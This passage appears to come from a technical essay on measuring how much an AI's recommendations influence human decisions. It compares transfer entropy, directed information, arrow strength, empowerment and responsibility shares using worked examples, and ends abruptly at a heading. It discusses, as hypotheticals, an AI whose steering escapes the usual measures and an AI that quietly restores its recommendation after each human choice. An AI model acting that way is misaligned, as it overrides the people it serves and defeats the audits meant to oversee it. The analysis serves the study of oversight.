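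Whether the measure detects lasting influence depends on how the user adapts. Suppose an AI picks one of two file formats at random on the first day, and the user adopts it that day and keeps it for good. The flow is 1 bit on the first day and zero on every later day, because her own past now predicts what she will do. Generalised directed information from the first day's advice to all later choices is therefore zero, even though the advice determined them all. If the AI instead teaches her randomly chosen answers to thirty yes-or-no questions, and she meets each question once in the following month, the measure gives 30 bits. It includes lasting influence that produces new behaviour but excludes influence that has become a habit, which it treats as the person's own memory.

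### Feedback loops

A similar problem arises when two parties copy each other. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example by Ay and Polani in which X copies Y's last state, Y copies X's last state, and both start with the same random bit. Each strongly affects the other, but transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Y's state can already be predicted perfectly from its own state two steps earlier, so X's past adds nothing. Directed information has the same defect because it also conditions on Y's past. Janzing and colleagues' own measure, arrow strength, gives 1 bit.

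They concede that this example is a little unfair, because no measure that uses only observed behaviour could distinguish this pair from two processes that each repeat themselves. They therefore add errors to the copying, which makes the influence detectable in principle. As the copying gets more reliable, the causal influence grows but transfer entropy shrinks. When the error rate drops from 10% to 3%, arrow strength rises from 0.531 to 0.806 bits, while transfer entropy falls from 0.211 to 0.126 bits.

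The approval example becomes a loop of this kind if the AI recommends whatever the human chose last time, as software often does with its default settings, and she still follows the recommendation 97% of the time. The analyst can already tell from her last choice what the AI will recommend, so the recommendation doesn't help predict her next choice. Directed information from AI to human therefore falls from 0.806 bits a round to zero. In the other direction it rises from zero to 0.194 bits, because her occasional deviations change later recommendations.

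This is right in one sense, since the AI only repeats her and everything new comes from her. But she depends on the recommendation as much as before. Anyone who took control of the AI could steer 97% of her choices, even though the record until then would have shown no flow of information from the AI to her. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that an agent has zero plasticity towards any environment whose signals are fully determined by the past. Real AI systems usually respond to new cases and outside evidence, so their outputs carry new information that the measure can detect.

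Feedback can also make the measured flow larger in the direction opposite to the message. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) discusses a scheme in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy channel. After each transmission, Bob sends her his current estimate of the message over a noiseless channel, and she replies with a correction. Granger causality, an econometric forerunner of transfer entropy, compares the errors of linear predictions. In this scheme it is larger from Bob to Alice than from Alice to Bob, even though the message comes from Alice. It is infinite from Bob to Alice because her corrections depend exactly on his estimates.

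A person who corrects an AI's drafts until they match what she means is in much the same position as Alice. Her corrections depend closely on the drafts, so we should expect a large information flow from the AI to her, but this does not show that the AI decided the content of the final text.

### Influence that belongs to both parties

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue that transfer entropy fails to measure information flow even in very simple systems. Under their strict definition, information now in Y flowed from X only if X's past alone is its source. Both of their examples use the exclusive-or rule of the staircase lamp.

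A lamp with a single push-button illustrates the first. Each press turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and someone tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to press. Transfer entropy from the button to the lamp is 1 bit. But without knowing the lamp's starting state, you can't tell from the record of presses whether the lamp is on. The lamp's past alone doesn't help predict its next state either. Only the presses and the lamp's past together determine that state, so James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overstates the flow by attributing the whole bit to the button.

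Calling this an overstatement depends on their strict definition. A person who can see the lamp before pressing the button decides whether it will be on, so 1 bit seems a fair measure of that control. The example is a stronger objection to the word "transfer" than to the 1-bit value.

Their other example, which is harder to dismiss, is the staircase lamp again, with two people tossing coins to set the switches and the lamp responding one step later. Transfer entropy from each switch to the lamp is zero. Conditioning on the other switch raises each value to 1 bit, so the two values add up to 2 bits, although the lamp has only 1 bit of entropy. An analyst who looked at a human and an AI one at a time could miss both contributions to a decision of this kind.

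James and colleagues trace both failures to the mistaken assumption that conditioning simply subtracts what the third variable contributes. They divide the information two inputs give about an output into four parts: what either input gives (redundant), what only the first gives, what only the second gives, and what appears only when both are known (synergistic). Conditioning on one input removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic part. They say directed information has the same flaw because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

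No method of calculating the four parts is generally accepted, but in the approval example they follow from the values already given. The recommendation adds nothing about the outcome once the choice is known, so the AI's unique part and the synergistic part are both zero, and the exclusive-or problem doesn't arise. That leaves 0.806 redundant bits and 0.194 bits unique to the human. The human's flow to the outcome is 1 bit if the redundant part is counted and 0.194 bits if it isn't, and the dispute is over who should get credit for information that both parties carry.

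### Prediction and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, had already defended transfer entropy in a way that covers many of these cases. They say transfer entropy measures predictive transfer, which is how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination's next state. Causal effect is how much changing the source would alter that state, and measuring it requires an intervention or equivalent knowledge of the mechanism. On this view, a transfer entropy of zero between two parties who copy each other is a correct measure of prediction, and is wrong only if someone reads it as a measure of causal effect.

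They illustrated the difference with a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update by the same fixed rule based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under their rule, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. Transfer entropy was almost zero in the background, where each cell's past predicts its future, and high where a glider was arriving. A measure based on interventions was about equally high in both places, since changing a neighbour would have changed the cell in both. Averaged over the whole automaton, the interventional measure was 0.523 bits for influence one cell to the right, compared with 0.080 bits for ordinary transfer entropy with a history of 16 steps.

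Transfer entropy can be brought close to causal effect. Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on the cell's other neighbour and cut the cell's history from 16 steps to one, the only past state that directly affects its next state. Transfer entropy then came to 0.521 bits. To approximate causal effect, they advise conditioning on every other direct cause, and only on those past states of the destination that are direct causes themselves.

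This advice also corrects the result for the copying loop. Y's next state depends directly on X and not on Y's own past, so the history should be empty. Transfer entropy then equals the mutual information, which is 1 bit for perfect copying and 0.806 bits with a 3% error rate. For the AI that repeats the human's last choice, using an empty history restores the 0.806 bits from AI to human. However, the analyst has to know the causal structure to choose the right history, and that structure is often what the analyst wants to find out.

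Directed information has a more formal connection to causal effect. Tsur and colleagues report that if nothing outside the record affects both parties, the product of the probabilities P(yₜ | yᵗ⁻¹, xᵗ) over all steps is the distribution of Y's sequence when someone sets X's whole sequence from outside. The average gap between this distribution and the one when X's sequence is only observed then equals the reverse flow, I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ). In the approval example, the reverse flow from human to AI is zero, so the human's responses have the same distribution whether the recommendations are observed or set. The notebook's author had doubted that directed information captures causation, because it seems to ignore hidden common causes, but writes that the paper behind this result made them less sure.

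A record supplies these probabilities only for combinations of moves that have occurred. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when there is flammable material nearby. If nobody has ever observed a short circuit near flammable material, transfer entropy can't reveal the link between short circuits and fires.

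## What interventions show about influence

An experimenter can create combinations of moves that are missing from the record. To test whether a person follows an AI or merely agrees with it, the experimenter can replace some of the AI's recommendations with random ones and see whether the person's choices change. The average causal effect, information flow and arrow strength are three ways to quantify the result. If we already know how the system works, as in the approval example, we can calculate all three without running the experiment.

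### Average causal effect and information flow

The average causal effect compares two settings of the cause. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, it is

ACE(X→Y) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

In the approval example, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.97 when someone sets the recommendation to 1, and with probability 0.03 when someone sets it to 0. The AI's average causal effect on the outcome is therefore 0.94. The human's effect on the outcome is 1, because the outcome is whatever choice someone sets for her. Her effect on the recommendation is 0. These effects are differences between probabilities, so they are not measured in bits, and they don't depend on how often the AI recommends each option.

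For outcomes with more than two values, researchers measure the average causal effect by comparing average outcomes. This measure misses an AI that makes an investor's returns much more volatile without changing their average. It also misses effects that reverse with circumstances. For example, if a coin toss sets the top switch of a staircase lamp, the bottom switch has an average causal effect of 0, even though flipping it would always turn the lamp on or off.

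Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, wanted a causal measure in bits. They compare the problem to tracing a river by adding a dye that the water doesn't normally contain. An experimenter could similarly inject random noise into a system and see where it turns up. But information doesn't add up as water does, so the amount of noise that arrives is not a direct measure of the flow in the undisturbed system. Their solution keeps the usual frequencies p(x) of the source and replaces the observed probabilities of the result with interventional ones:

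I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ],

where the sums are over x, y and x′. Without the do's, this is ordinary mutual information. With them, it is the mutual information an experimenter would find if she set X at random with its usual frequencies, ignoring everything that normally determines X.

A second version also sets, or "imposes" in Ay and Polani's term, a third variable. In the approval example, with nothing imposed, the flow to the outcome is 0.806 bits from the AI and 1 bit from the human. Imposing the AI's recommendation reduces the human's flow to 0.194 bits, and imposing the human's choice reduces the AI's to zero. Directed information gave the same four values because, in this example, nothing outside the record affects both parties and the order of moves is known. The two measures differ in harder cases. In the copying loop, for instance, information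 flow detects the influence that transfer entropy misses.

### Agreement without contact

Suppose a fair coin E determines the evidence in each round. The AI reads the evidence correctly, so its recommendation A always equals E. The human never sees the recommendation. She reads the same evidence on her own and gets it wrong 3% of the time, so her choice matches the recommendation in 97% of rounds. The record of recommendations and choices therefore looks the same as in the approval example, and directed information from AI to human is again 0.806 bits a round. It would be 1 bit if she never misread the evidence.

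An experimenter who changed the recommendation would find no effect on the human. The average causal effect and the information flow from AI to human are both zero, whereas in the approval example they are 0.94 and 0.806 bits, respectively.

Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, explains what directed information measures in such cases. His definition uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

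D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂ (P/Q).

It is zero when the two are identical. For any two separate sets of variables S and T in a causal graph, Raginsky defines the directed information from T to S as the divergence between what S indicates about T when someone observes S and when someone sets S, averaged over the usual values of S:

I(T→S) = D( P(T|S) ‖ P(T|do(S)) ).

Tsur and colleagues report that the reverse flow equals the gap between observing a sequence and setting it. This equality is the special case for two whole sequences.

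An analyst who observes the human's choice can infer much about the AI's recommendation, but one who sets the choice learns nothing about it. The difference is 0.806 bits, which is the size of the error an analyst would make by treating observed choices as interventions. The error is just as large when the human and the AI read the same evidence as when the human follows the AI's advice. When a common cause is the only connection between them, Raginsky's directed information has the same value in both directions. Massey's formula, applied to a record that omits the evidence, instead assigns the whole amount to whichever party moves first.

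Recording the evidence can solve the problem. Pearl's back-door criterion says which variables an analyst has to record in order to calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone. In Raginsky's version, the recorded variables must not be effects of the variable that the intervention sets. Once the analyst conditions on them, the gap between observing and setting must also vanish. The evidence meets both conditions here, which gives

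P(h|do(a)) = Σ P(h|a,e) P(e),

where the sum is over the possible evidence e.

However, this formula needs the probability of each choice when the recommendation contradicts the evidence. If the AI is always right, its recommendations never contradict the evidence, so the record of evidence, recommendations and choices is the same whether the human follows the AI or reads the evidence herself.

If the AI misreads the evidence in one round out of ten and the human follows its recommendation 97% of the time, she usually makes the same mistakes, and the directed information from AI to human, given the evidence, is 0.346 bits a round. If she reads the evidence herself, the directed information is zero. The rounds in which the AI is wrong distinguish these two cases. In practice, an analyst may be unable to record everything that both parties know. Randomising the recommendations avoids this problem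 because they then don't depend on the evidence.

Agreement can also hide whether a human's veto works. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two variables copy the same coin flip and a third always matches them. Suppose the first two are the choices of a human and an AI, and the third is the outcome. The outcome might follow the human's choice whatever the AI does, or it might follow her choice only when the AI agrees and otherwise be random. The record is the same in both cases because the human and the AI never disagree. When the AI's choice is imposed, the information flow from the human to the outcome is 1 bit in the first case and about 0.31 bits in the second. It would be zero if the outcome always followed the AI.

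### Arrow strength

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of individual arrows in a causal graph. They picture each arrow as a wire that carries the value of one variable to the mechanism that produces another. They cut the wire and feed the mechanism random values instead, drawn from the original variable's distribution but independent of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of all the variables before the cut and the one after it.

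For a single arrow from X to Y, with Z standing for all of Y's other direct causes, this comes to

C(X→Y) = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [ P(y|x,z) / Σ P(y|x′,z) P(x′) ].

The numerator is the probability of y with the wire intact. The denominator is its probability after the cut, averaged over the random input x′.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the operation with a vaccine. Older people ask for it more often, but it also fails more often in older people. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one. In the approval example, an experimenter could cut the arrow from AI to human by shuffling the recommendations among the rounds before the human sees them. Before the cut, the two combinations in which she agrees with the AI each have probability 0.485, and the two in which she disagrees each have probability 0.015.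 After the cut, all four have probability 0.25. The divergence is

0.97 log₂ (0.485/0.25) + 0.03 log₂ (0.015/0.25) = 0.806 bits.

They chose this measure because it satisfies five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still fit the data.
- If the graph consists only of X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. This postulate is called locality.
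- The strength of X → Y is at least I(X;Y|Z), where Z stands for Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set of arrows within it.

Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five. The average causal effect violates the first, as the staircase lamp shows. Information flow with Z imposed violates locality, because its value can depend on whether Z causes X or X causes Z, even when their joint distribution is the same.

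The fourth postulate accounts for cases like the motor-driven staircase switch, where conditioning on Z hides X's influence because X copies Z. Janzing and colleagues prove that arrow strength equals the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) plus the divergence between the distributions of Y given Z before and after the cut. This divergence is zero when X and Z are independent. According to *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018), arrow strength similarly accounts for sequences in which a process's own past predicts it well but does not cause it.

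The fifth postulate doesn't hold in reverse, since a set of arrows can be strong even when each arrow in it has zero strength. Suppose an AI makes a recommendation by coin toss, three reviewers each copy it, and the majority decides. Cutting one reviewer's vote changes nothing because the other two still carry the decision, so each of the three arrows has zero strength. Together, the arrows have a strength of 1 bit. Auditors who tested one reviewer at a time would find that no vote mattered.

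When one AI sends the same coin toss to a thousand people who always follow it, the AI's arrows have a total strength of 1,000 bits, because the strengths of arrows into different variables add up. The AI generates only one bit of new information. The total reflects how widely its influence spreads, which the entropy of its recommendations does not.

### The last link in the approval example

The strength of the arrow from AI to human is 0.806 bits, and that of the arrow from human to outcome is 1 bit. These strengths match the AI's and the human's empowerment, respectively. Like empowerment, they are not shares of the outcome.

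The second value would stay at 1 bit if the human copied every recommendation without reading it. Cutting her arrow means replacing her clicks with random ones, so the outcome would no longer match what she chose, whatever her reason for choosing it. A relay that took her place and passed each recommendation straight to the outcome would also have an arrow with a strength of 1 bit.

This follows from locality, for which Janzing and colleagues have a good argument. If the strength of the last arrow depended on how her choice came about, it would partly measure information flowing to her instead of from her. 1 bit is the correct answer to whether her click matters. Someone who rubber-stamps therefore still gets full credit under a correct causal measure of the last arrow, and more data or a better experiment wouldn't change this.

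Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, deliberately give up locality. They consider a chain in which each party usually passes on the message it received, and measure the effect of the middle party's action given that message. In the approval example, their measure gives the human 0.04 bits in a round where she follows the recommendation and 5.06 bits in one where she departs from it. They argue that there are reasons to take account of what a cause itself received, but don't claim that this is the correct view.

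### An AI that cancels every disturbance

An AI can also control an outcome by preventing it from changing. Suppose a fair coin flip sets a disturbance D to 0 or 1 in each round. The AI sees D and plays U = D. The outcome, D XOR U, is 1 when D and U differ and 0 when they match, so here it is always 0.

The outcome has no entropy, so no variable can share information with it. Transfer entropy from the AI's action U to the outcome is therefore zero, with or without conditioning on D. If an experimenter sets U to either value without regard to D, the outcome is 1 with probability 1/2. Both settings have the same effect, so information flow and the average causal effect are also zero. Imposing D doesn't change this, because the AI's action is then fixed too.

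Arrow strength does detect the AI here. Cutting the arrow from U to the outcome and feeding in an independent coin toss lowers the probability of the actual outcome from 1 to 0.5, so the arrow's strength is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

But the same calculation also gives the arrow from D a strength of 1 bit. This is a problem if D is a human's choice, because the AI cancels whatever she picks, yet the human and the AI are assigned the same arrow strength.

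| Measure of influence on the outcome | Human's choice D | AI's action U |
|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, nothing else imposed | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Arrow strength | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, if the AI sees D before acting | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance that the outcome is still 0 after someone sets the variable | 100% | 50% |

Schamberg and colleagues make a related criticism with the example of a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly but lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill would have no total effect, but the set of arrows involved would still have a positive strength under the fifth postulate. A positive strength therefore shows that the links matter, but it doesn't show that the party at the start of them can change the result.

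The measures in the last two rows of the table do distinguish the human from the AI. Empowerment accounts for the AI's reaction, so the human's empowerment is zero. The measure in the last row compares the outcome under each intervention with the outcome under no intervention. The AI can still cancel a choice set for the human, but setting the AI's own action prevents this. The average causal effect does not capture this difference because it compares two settings of U, both of which disable the AI's response.

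Information flow can also reveal the AI's role indirectly. The flow from D to the outcome is zero while the AI acts freely but rises to 1 bit when an experimenter imposes the AI's action. Ay and Polani give an example with the same structure and note that imposing a variable can increase a flow as well as reduce it.

These zeros don't depend on perfect cancelling. If the AI gets D wrong in 3% of rounds, the outcome is 1 in those rounds, but the AI's action alone still gives no information about when they occur. Conditioning on D raises transfer entropy to 0.194 bits, all from the AI's mistakes, while arrow strength remains 1 bit.

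A thermostat works in much the same way. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes Friedman's thermostat, named after the economist Milton Friedman, who compared a central bank controlling the money supply to a thermostat. A good thermostat keeps the indoor temperature constant by turning up the furnace when it is cold outside. The furnace setting then correlates with the outdoor temperature, but neither correlates with the indoor temperature, although both affect it.

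Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this kind. It held a variable close to zero against a random disturbance by continually adjusting its output in proportion to the remaining error. The variable's correlation with the controller's output was 0.002 and its correlation with the disturbance was 0.043, both too small to distinguish from zero. But the correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although these two had no direct causal link.

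Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that such cancellations don't happen. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, variables are independent only when the causal graph requires it. An exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence in most systems, but control systems are designed to produce it, so it persists even with more data or small changes to the system.

Two variables can have zero correlation and still share mutual information. Kennaway also considers the voltage across a capacitor and the current through it. The current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change, so the two are uncorrelated over a long run, but measurements taken close together in time still show the connection. When he sampled a randomly varying voltage at intervals too long for one reading to help predict the next, almost all the mutual information between voltage and current disappeared.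 An AI's corrections could similarly be missed in a log with infrequent entries.

Arrow strength avoids these zeros only because it uses extra knowledge. To calculate the 1 bit, an analyst has to know what would happen if U and D differed, and they never differ in the record of a perfect regulator. That record is equally consistent with an outcome that is always 0 for reasons unrelated to the human or the AI. The 1 bit also doesn't indicate a takeover, since a thermostat that everyone in the house is happy with would have the same value.

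### An AI with a fixed goal

Suppose that the AI, instead of varying its actions as in the last example, recommends option 1 in every round and the human always follows. Transfer entropy and directed information are zero for a constant recommendation, as before, and so is information flow. Arrow strength is zero too, because the random input that replaces the recommendation has the same frequencies as the original. It is therefore also always 1, and cutting the arrow changes nothing. The human's arrow to the outcome has zero strength for the same reason, so by this measure neither party has any influence.

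None of these measures can exceed the entropy of the AI's recommendations. For arrow strength, this is because the random input equals the original value x with probability P(x). The denominator in the formula is therefore at least P(x) times the numerator, so the ratio is at most 1/P(x). Arrow strength is the average log₂ of this ratio, so it is at most the average of log₂(1/P(x)), which is the entropy.

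If the human always follows the AI, the arrow from the AI to the human has a strength of 1 bit when the AI recommends option 1 in half the rounds. The strength falls to 0.469 bits when the AI recommends it in 90% of rounds, 0.081 bits at 99%, and zero at 100%. So the AI appears to have less influence the more consistently it recommends option 1, although the human's dependence on it never changes.

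Comparing two interventions avoids this problem. Setting the recommendation to 1 makes the outcome 1, and setting it to 0 makes the outcome 0, so the average causal effect is 1 at all these frequencies. The AI's empowerment is also 1 bit throughout, because the maximum includes recommendations that the AI never makes.

Both values depend on what the human would do if the AI recommended option 0, which the record can't show. If she wanted option 1 anyway and ignored the advice, the record would look the same, but the average causal effect and the AI's empowerment would both be zero. Zero bits therefore reasonably describes how much the record reveals about the AI's influence, but it isn't evidence that the AI has none.

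Schamberg and colleagues use a lottery to explain the difference. Winning has a large effect on how much a person spends, so the average causal effect is large. Mutual information measures how much of the variation in people's spending is due to the lottery, which is very little because so few people win. If the odds are one in a million, whether someone has won has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, and its mutual information with spending can't be higher than that.

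To measure particular values of a cause in bits, they define the specific total effect of x on Y:

STE(x→Y) = D( P(Y|do(x)) ‖ Σ P(x′) P(Y|do(x′)) ).

The specific effect compares the result of setting X to x with the result of letting X vary at its usual frequencies. Its average over those frequencies is Ay and Polani's information flow. If the AI recommends option 1 in 99% of rounds and the human always follows it, the specific effect of recommending option 0 is 6.64 bits, while that of recommending option 1 is only 0.014 bits. The measure therefore gives a high value to the rare exception and almost none to the recommendation the AI uses to steer, because its baseline is the usual course of events, which the AI already determines.

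Another approach is to change how often the cause takes each value. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses effective information, which is the mutual information between cause and effect when an experimenter makes every value of the cause equally likely. This measure depends only on how the effect responds to the cause, so it doesn't fall when the AI usually makes the same recommendation. Effective information is 1 bit for the AI that always recommends option 1 to a human who would follow either recommendation.

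Effective information is similar to empowerment, since both replace the actual frequencies of actions with other weights. Effective information gives every action equal weight. For the emergency stop that works half the time, it is 0.311 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.322 bits. But equal weights can make a powerful action look weak when there are many useless ones, so an AI with one decisive action among thousands would appear to have almost no influence. For the keypad with ten thousand codes, the effective information from code to door is about 0.0015 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit.

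Measures in bits miss a fixed goal when they weight the AI's actions by how often it takes them, so the problem is the weighting rather than the unit. Such measures are poor at detecting an AI that always pushes in the same direction. The alternatives require someone to choose what to compare the AI's behaviour with, and that choice can change the result. If a human always follows the AI's advice but would choose option 1 in 60% of rounds without it, recommending option 1 raises the probability of that choice by 0.4 compared with giving no advice, but by 1 compared with giving the opposite advice. A large effect can also be harmless. A car that always reminds its driver to fasten the seat belt may strongly affect whether the driver does so, but few drivers would call that a loss of control.

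## The human's own share when the human has the final say

In the approval example, the arrow from the human to the outcome has a strength of 1 bit, although most of that information came from the AI. Two measures are meant to separate what the human adds from what she passes on. Both rank the human and the AI in the same order by contribution, but they give different amounts.

### The responsibility share

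Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted to know how far operators cause the outcomes for which others hold them accountable. Their measure is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z),

where Z is the resulting action and "automation" stands for everything the automated part measured, inferred and selected. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The numerator is what remains uncertain to an observer who knows everything about the automation. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human, because their model contains no other source of noise. The share is 0 if the automation's state settles the action and 1 if the action is independent of it.

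In the approval example, the outcome has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.194 bits remain once an observer knows the recommendation. The human's responsibility share is therefore about 19%. If the AI quietly restores its recommendation after every choice she makes, the recommendation determines the final outcome, and her share is correctly 0.

### Tracing variation to its source

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) introduces the other measure and explains it with trains. Train A is late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the delay that B adds to what it inherited from A. Another example has three authors who each add a section to a document and pass it on. Measured by ordinary interventions, the last author has the most influence because she could have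 changed all three sections, even though she wrote only one.

To calculate the contributions, an analyst writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term, which represents whatever those causes don't determine. Substituting these functions into one another expresses the outcome in noise terms alone. A party's contribution is then the drop in uncertainty about the outcome when an observer learns that party's noise term. This drop depends on which other noise terms the observer already knows, so Janzing and colleagues average it over every order in which the observer could learn them. This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The contributions add up to the entropy of the outcome, so they are shares of it, unlike empowerment values and arrow strengths.

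In the approval example, the AI's noise term is the coin toss behind its recommendation. The human's noise term can be a variable that is 1 in the 3% of rounds when she deviates and 0 otherwise. The outcome adds no noise, so there are only two noise terms and two possible orders for them.

| What the observer learns first | AI's contribution (bits) | Human's contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | 0.806 | 0.194 |
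| Whether the human deviates | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.903 | 0.097 |

The human gets nothing in the second row because knowing that she will deviate doesn't help predict the outcome until the observer also knows what she is deviating from. The 0.194 bits therefore depend on both noise terms. The responsibility share gives all 0.194 bits to the human, while the average gives her half. Averaging is arguably unnecessary here because the AI moves first. Janzing and colleagues accept a fixed order when time gives the only causal order, as in a single process that unfolds step by step. The two measures agree when the AI is placed first.

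The averaged value also depends on what the human would have done in the same round if the AI had recommended the other option, which the record can't show. Suppose she follows the recommendation in 94% of rounds and tosses a coin instead in the other 6%. Half of these tosses match the recommendation by chance, so she still agrees with it 97% of the time. But now her noise term sometimes settles the outcome by itself, and her contribution rises from 0.097 to 0.127 bits. These two values are the extremes consistent with the record.

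Janzing and colleagues defend this dependence with the example of an encrypted text. Without the key, the encrypted version is statistically independent of the original, yet few people would deny that the original contributed to it. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't make the number any easier to obtain for a human overseer.

Intrinsic contribution has an advantage when the AI, too, passes on something it received. If the AI recommends whatever the human chose last time, intrinsic contribution attributes all the variation to her. Her responsibility share stays at 0.194, because that measure attributes the recommendation to the automation regardless of its source. The two measures also differ when the human and the AI read the same evidence and she never sees the recommendation. The AI's intrinsic contribution is then zero, but the human's responsibility share is still 0.194,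 as if she had been following advice.

But tracing everything to its source can deny credit to people who deserve it. A doctor who reads every scan correctly and ignores the AI has an intrinsic contribution of zero, since her diagnosis adds no variation beyond what is in the scan.

### An operator who can always override

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or a non-target. An operator sees the classification and also observes for herself a property of the object that the system doesn't use. She can spare an object the system classified as a target or engage one it classified as a non-target, and her choice is final.

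The model uses signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty. The operator and the system each get a reading that is higher on average for targets. The sensitivity of each is the distance between its average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. The system classifies an object as a target if its reading exceeds a fixed threshold. A rational operator uses two thresholds for engaging an object, a low one if the system classified it as a target and a high one if it did not. The more reliable the system, the further apart she should set them, until her own reading hardly ever changes the decision.

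In Douer and Meyer's calculations, one object in five is a target. The operator's share is below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When she is more than three times as sensitive as the system, her share is almost 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because poor advice gives her less reason to change her mind.

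The operator's share also rises when her preferences differ from those built into the system. When the system is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% if the two weigh mistakes similarly, but reaches 40–50% if their decision criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who minds civilian deaths far more than the system's designers did should therefore give its advice less weight, however sensitive its sensors are.

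This result assumes that she knows how the system sets its threshold. If she doesn't know that an AI's aims differ from hers, she will rely on it as if they were the same, and her share will stay low despite the difference.

In the model, the operator's share is the same whether she has to approve each engagement or merely has the power to abort it, because she receives the same information and her decision has the same effect. Douer and Meyer point out that the model leaves out time. If a distracted operator does nothing, the attack doesn't happen when her approval is required, but it goes ahead when she only has the power to abort.

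They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and the model's results support this. A low share isn't a sign of negligence, though, because the operator in these calculations is perfectly rational and would make worse decisions if she overrode the system more often. The share also doesn't reflect the stakes, since a refusal that saves a village counts no more than one that saves a missile, and it doesn't capture the effect of a veto that works without anyone using it.

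### People in the laboratory

Real operators aren't perfectly rational. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students play factory quality inspectors. The students saw each item as a rectangle, longer on average if the item was defective, along with a red or green signal from a classification system, and then accepted or rejected the item. Half the students had rectangles that were easy to tell apart (a sensitivity of 2.3), and half had difficult ones (a sensitivity of 1). Every student worked with both a good system (a sensitivity of 2.3) and a poor one (a sensitivity of 1).

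In a second experiment, 30 other students all worked with difficult rectangles and two good systems. One system weighted mistakes the same way the students' payoffs did. The other was so biased toward reporting defects that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of intact ones.

| Student's sensitivity | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Good | 12% | 46% |
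| 2.3 | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | Good | 47% | 60% |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good but overanxious | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions. But in both conditions that paired weak students with a good system whose priorities matched theirs, the measured share was more than 30 percentage points above the predicted share. Douer and Meyer found that these students overrated their own ability. The students' decisions were less accurate than the system's classifications, so they would have done better to follow the coloured signal and ignore the rectangle.

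A calculation with Douer and Meyer's model shows that the extra share comes from overriding the system too often. An ideal inspector with weak eyesight would override the good system on about 1.6% of items. An inspector who used the students' average thresholds from the second experiment would override it on about 10%, and about six in ten of these overrides would be wrong. Wrong overrides raise the inspector's share just as correct ones do.

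The students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the conditions, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. But the ratings depended mainly on how good the students thought the system was, and less on what they had actually contributed. Someone who wrongly believes an AI performs poorly might therefore overestimate their own contribution.

### Mistakes, rules and constant advice

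Random errors are a more serious problem for the share when a person's judgement is good. Suppose that 3% of the commands a programming assistant proposes are dangerous. A careful user reads every command and refuses exactly the dangerous ones. A careless user refuses 3% at random, so both users approve 97%.

If the automation's variables include the text of the command, the text determines the careful user's answer, because she applies the same sound rule every time. Her responsibility share is therefore 0%. The careless user's answers don't depend on the text, so his share is 100%. This ranks the two users backwards. If the record contains only the fact that the assistant asked for permission, the request never varies, and both users have a share of 100%.

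This happens because the share measures unpredictability, and a consistent rule is predictable. Intrinsic contribution has the same weakness, since a rule without noise contributes nothing. Douer and Meyer designed their measure for operators who have information of their own, where it makes more sense. A user who refuses a harmless-looking deletion because she knows the folder holds the only copy of her thesis would get credit for the refusal.

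An AI that always pushes the same way distorts the share even more. In the approval example, if the human still follows 97% of recommendations, her share is 19% when the AI recommends option 1 in half the rounds, 36% when it does so in 90% of them and 81% when it does so in 99%. When the AI always recommends option 1, her share is 100%, because its advice no longer explains any of the variation in the outcome. An auditor who relied on this figure would hold her fully responsible for outcomes that the AI may have steered.

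### Responsibility for one decision

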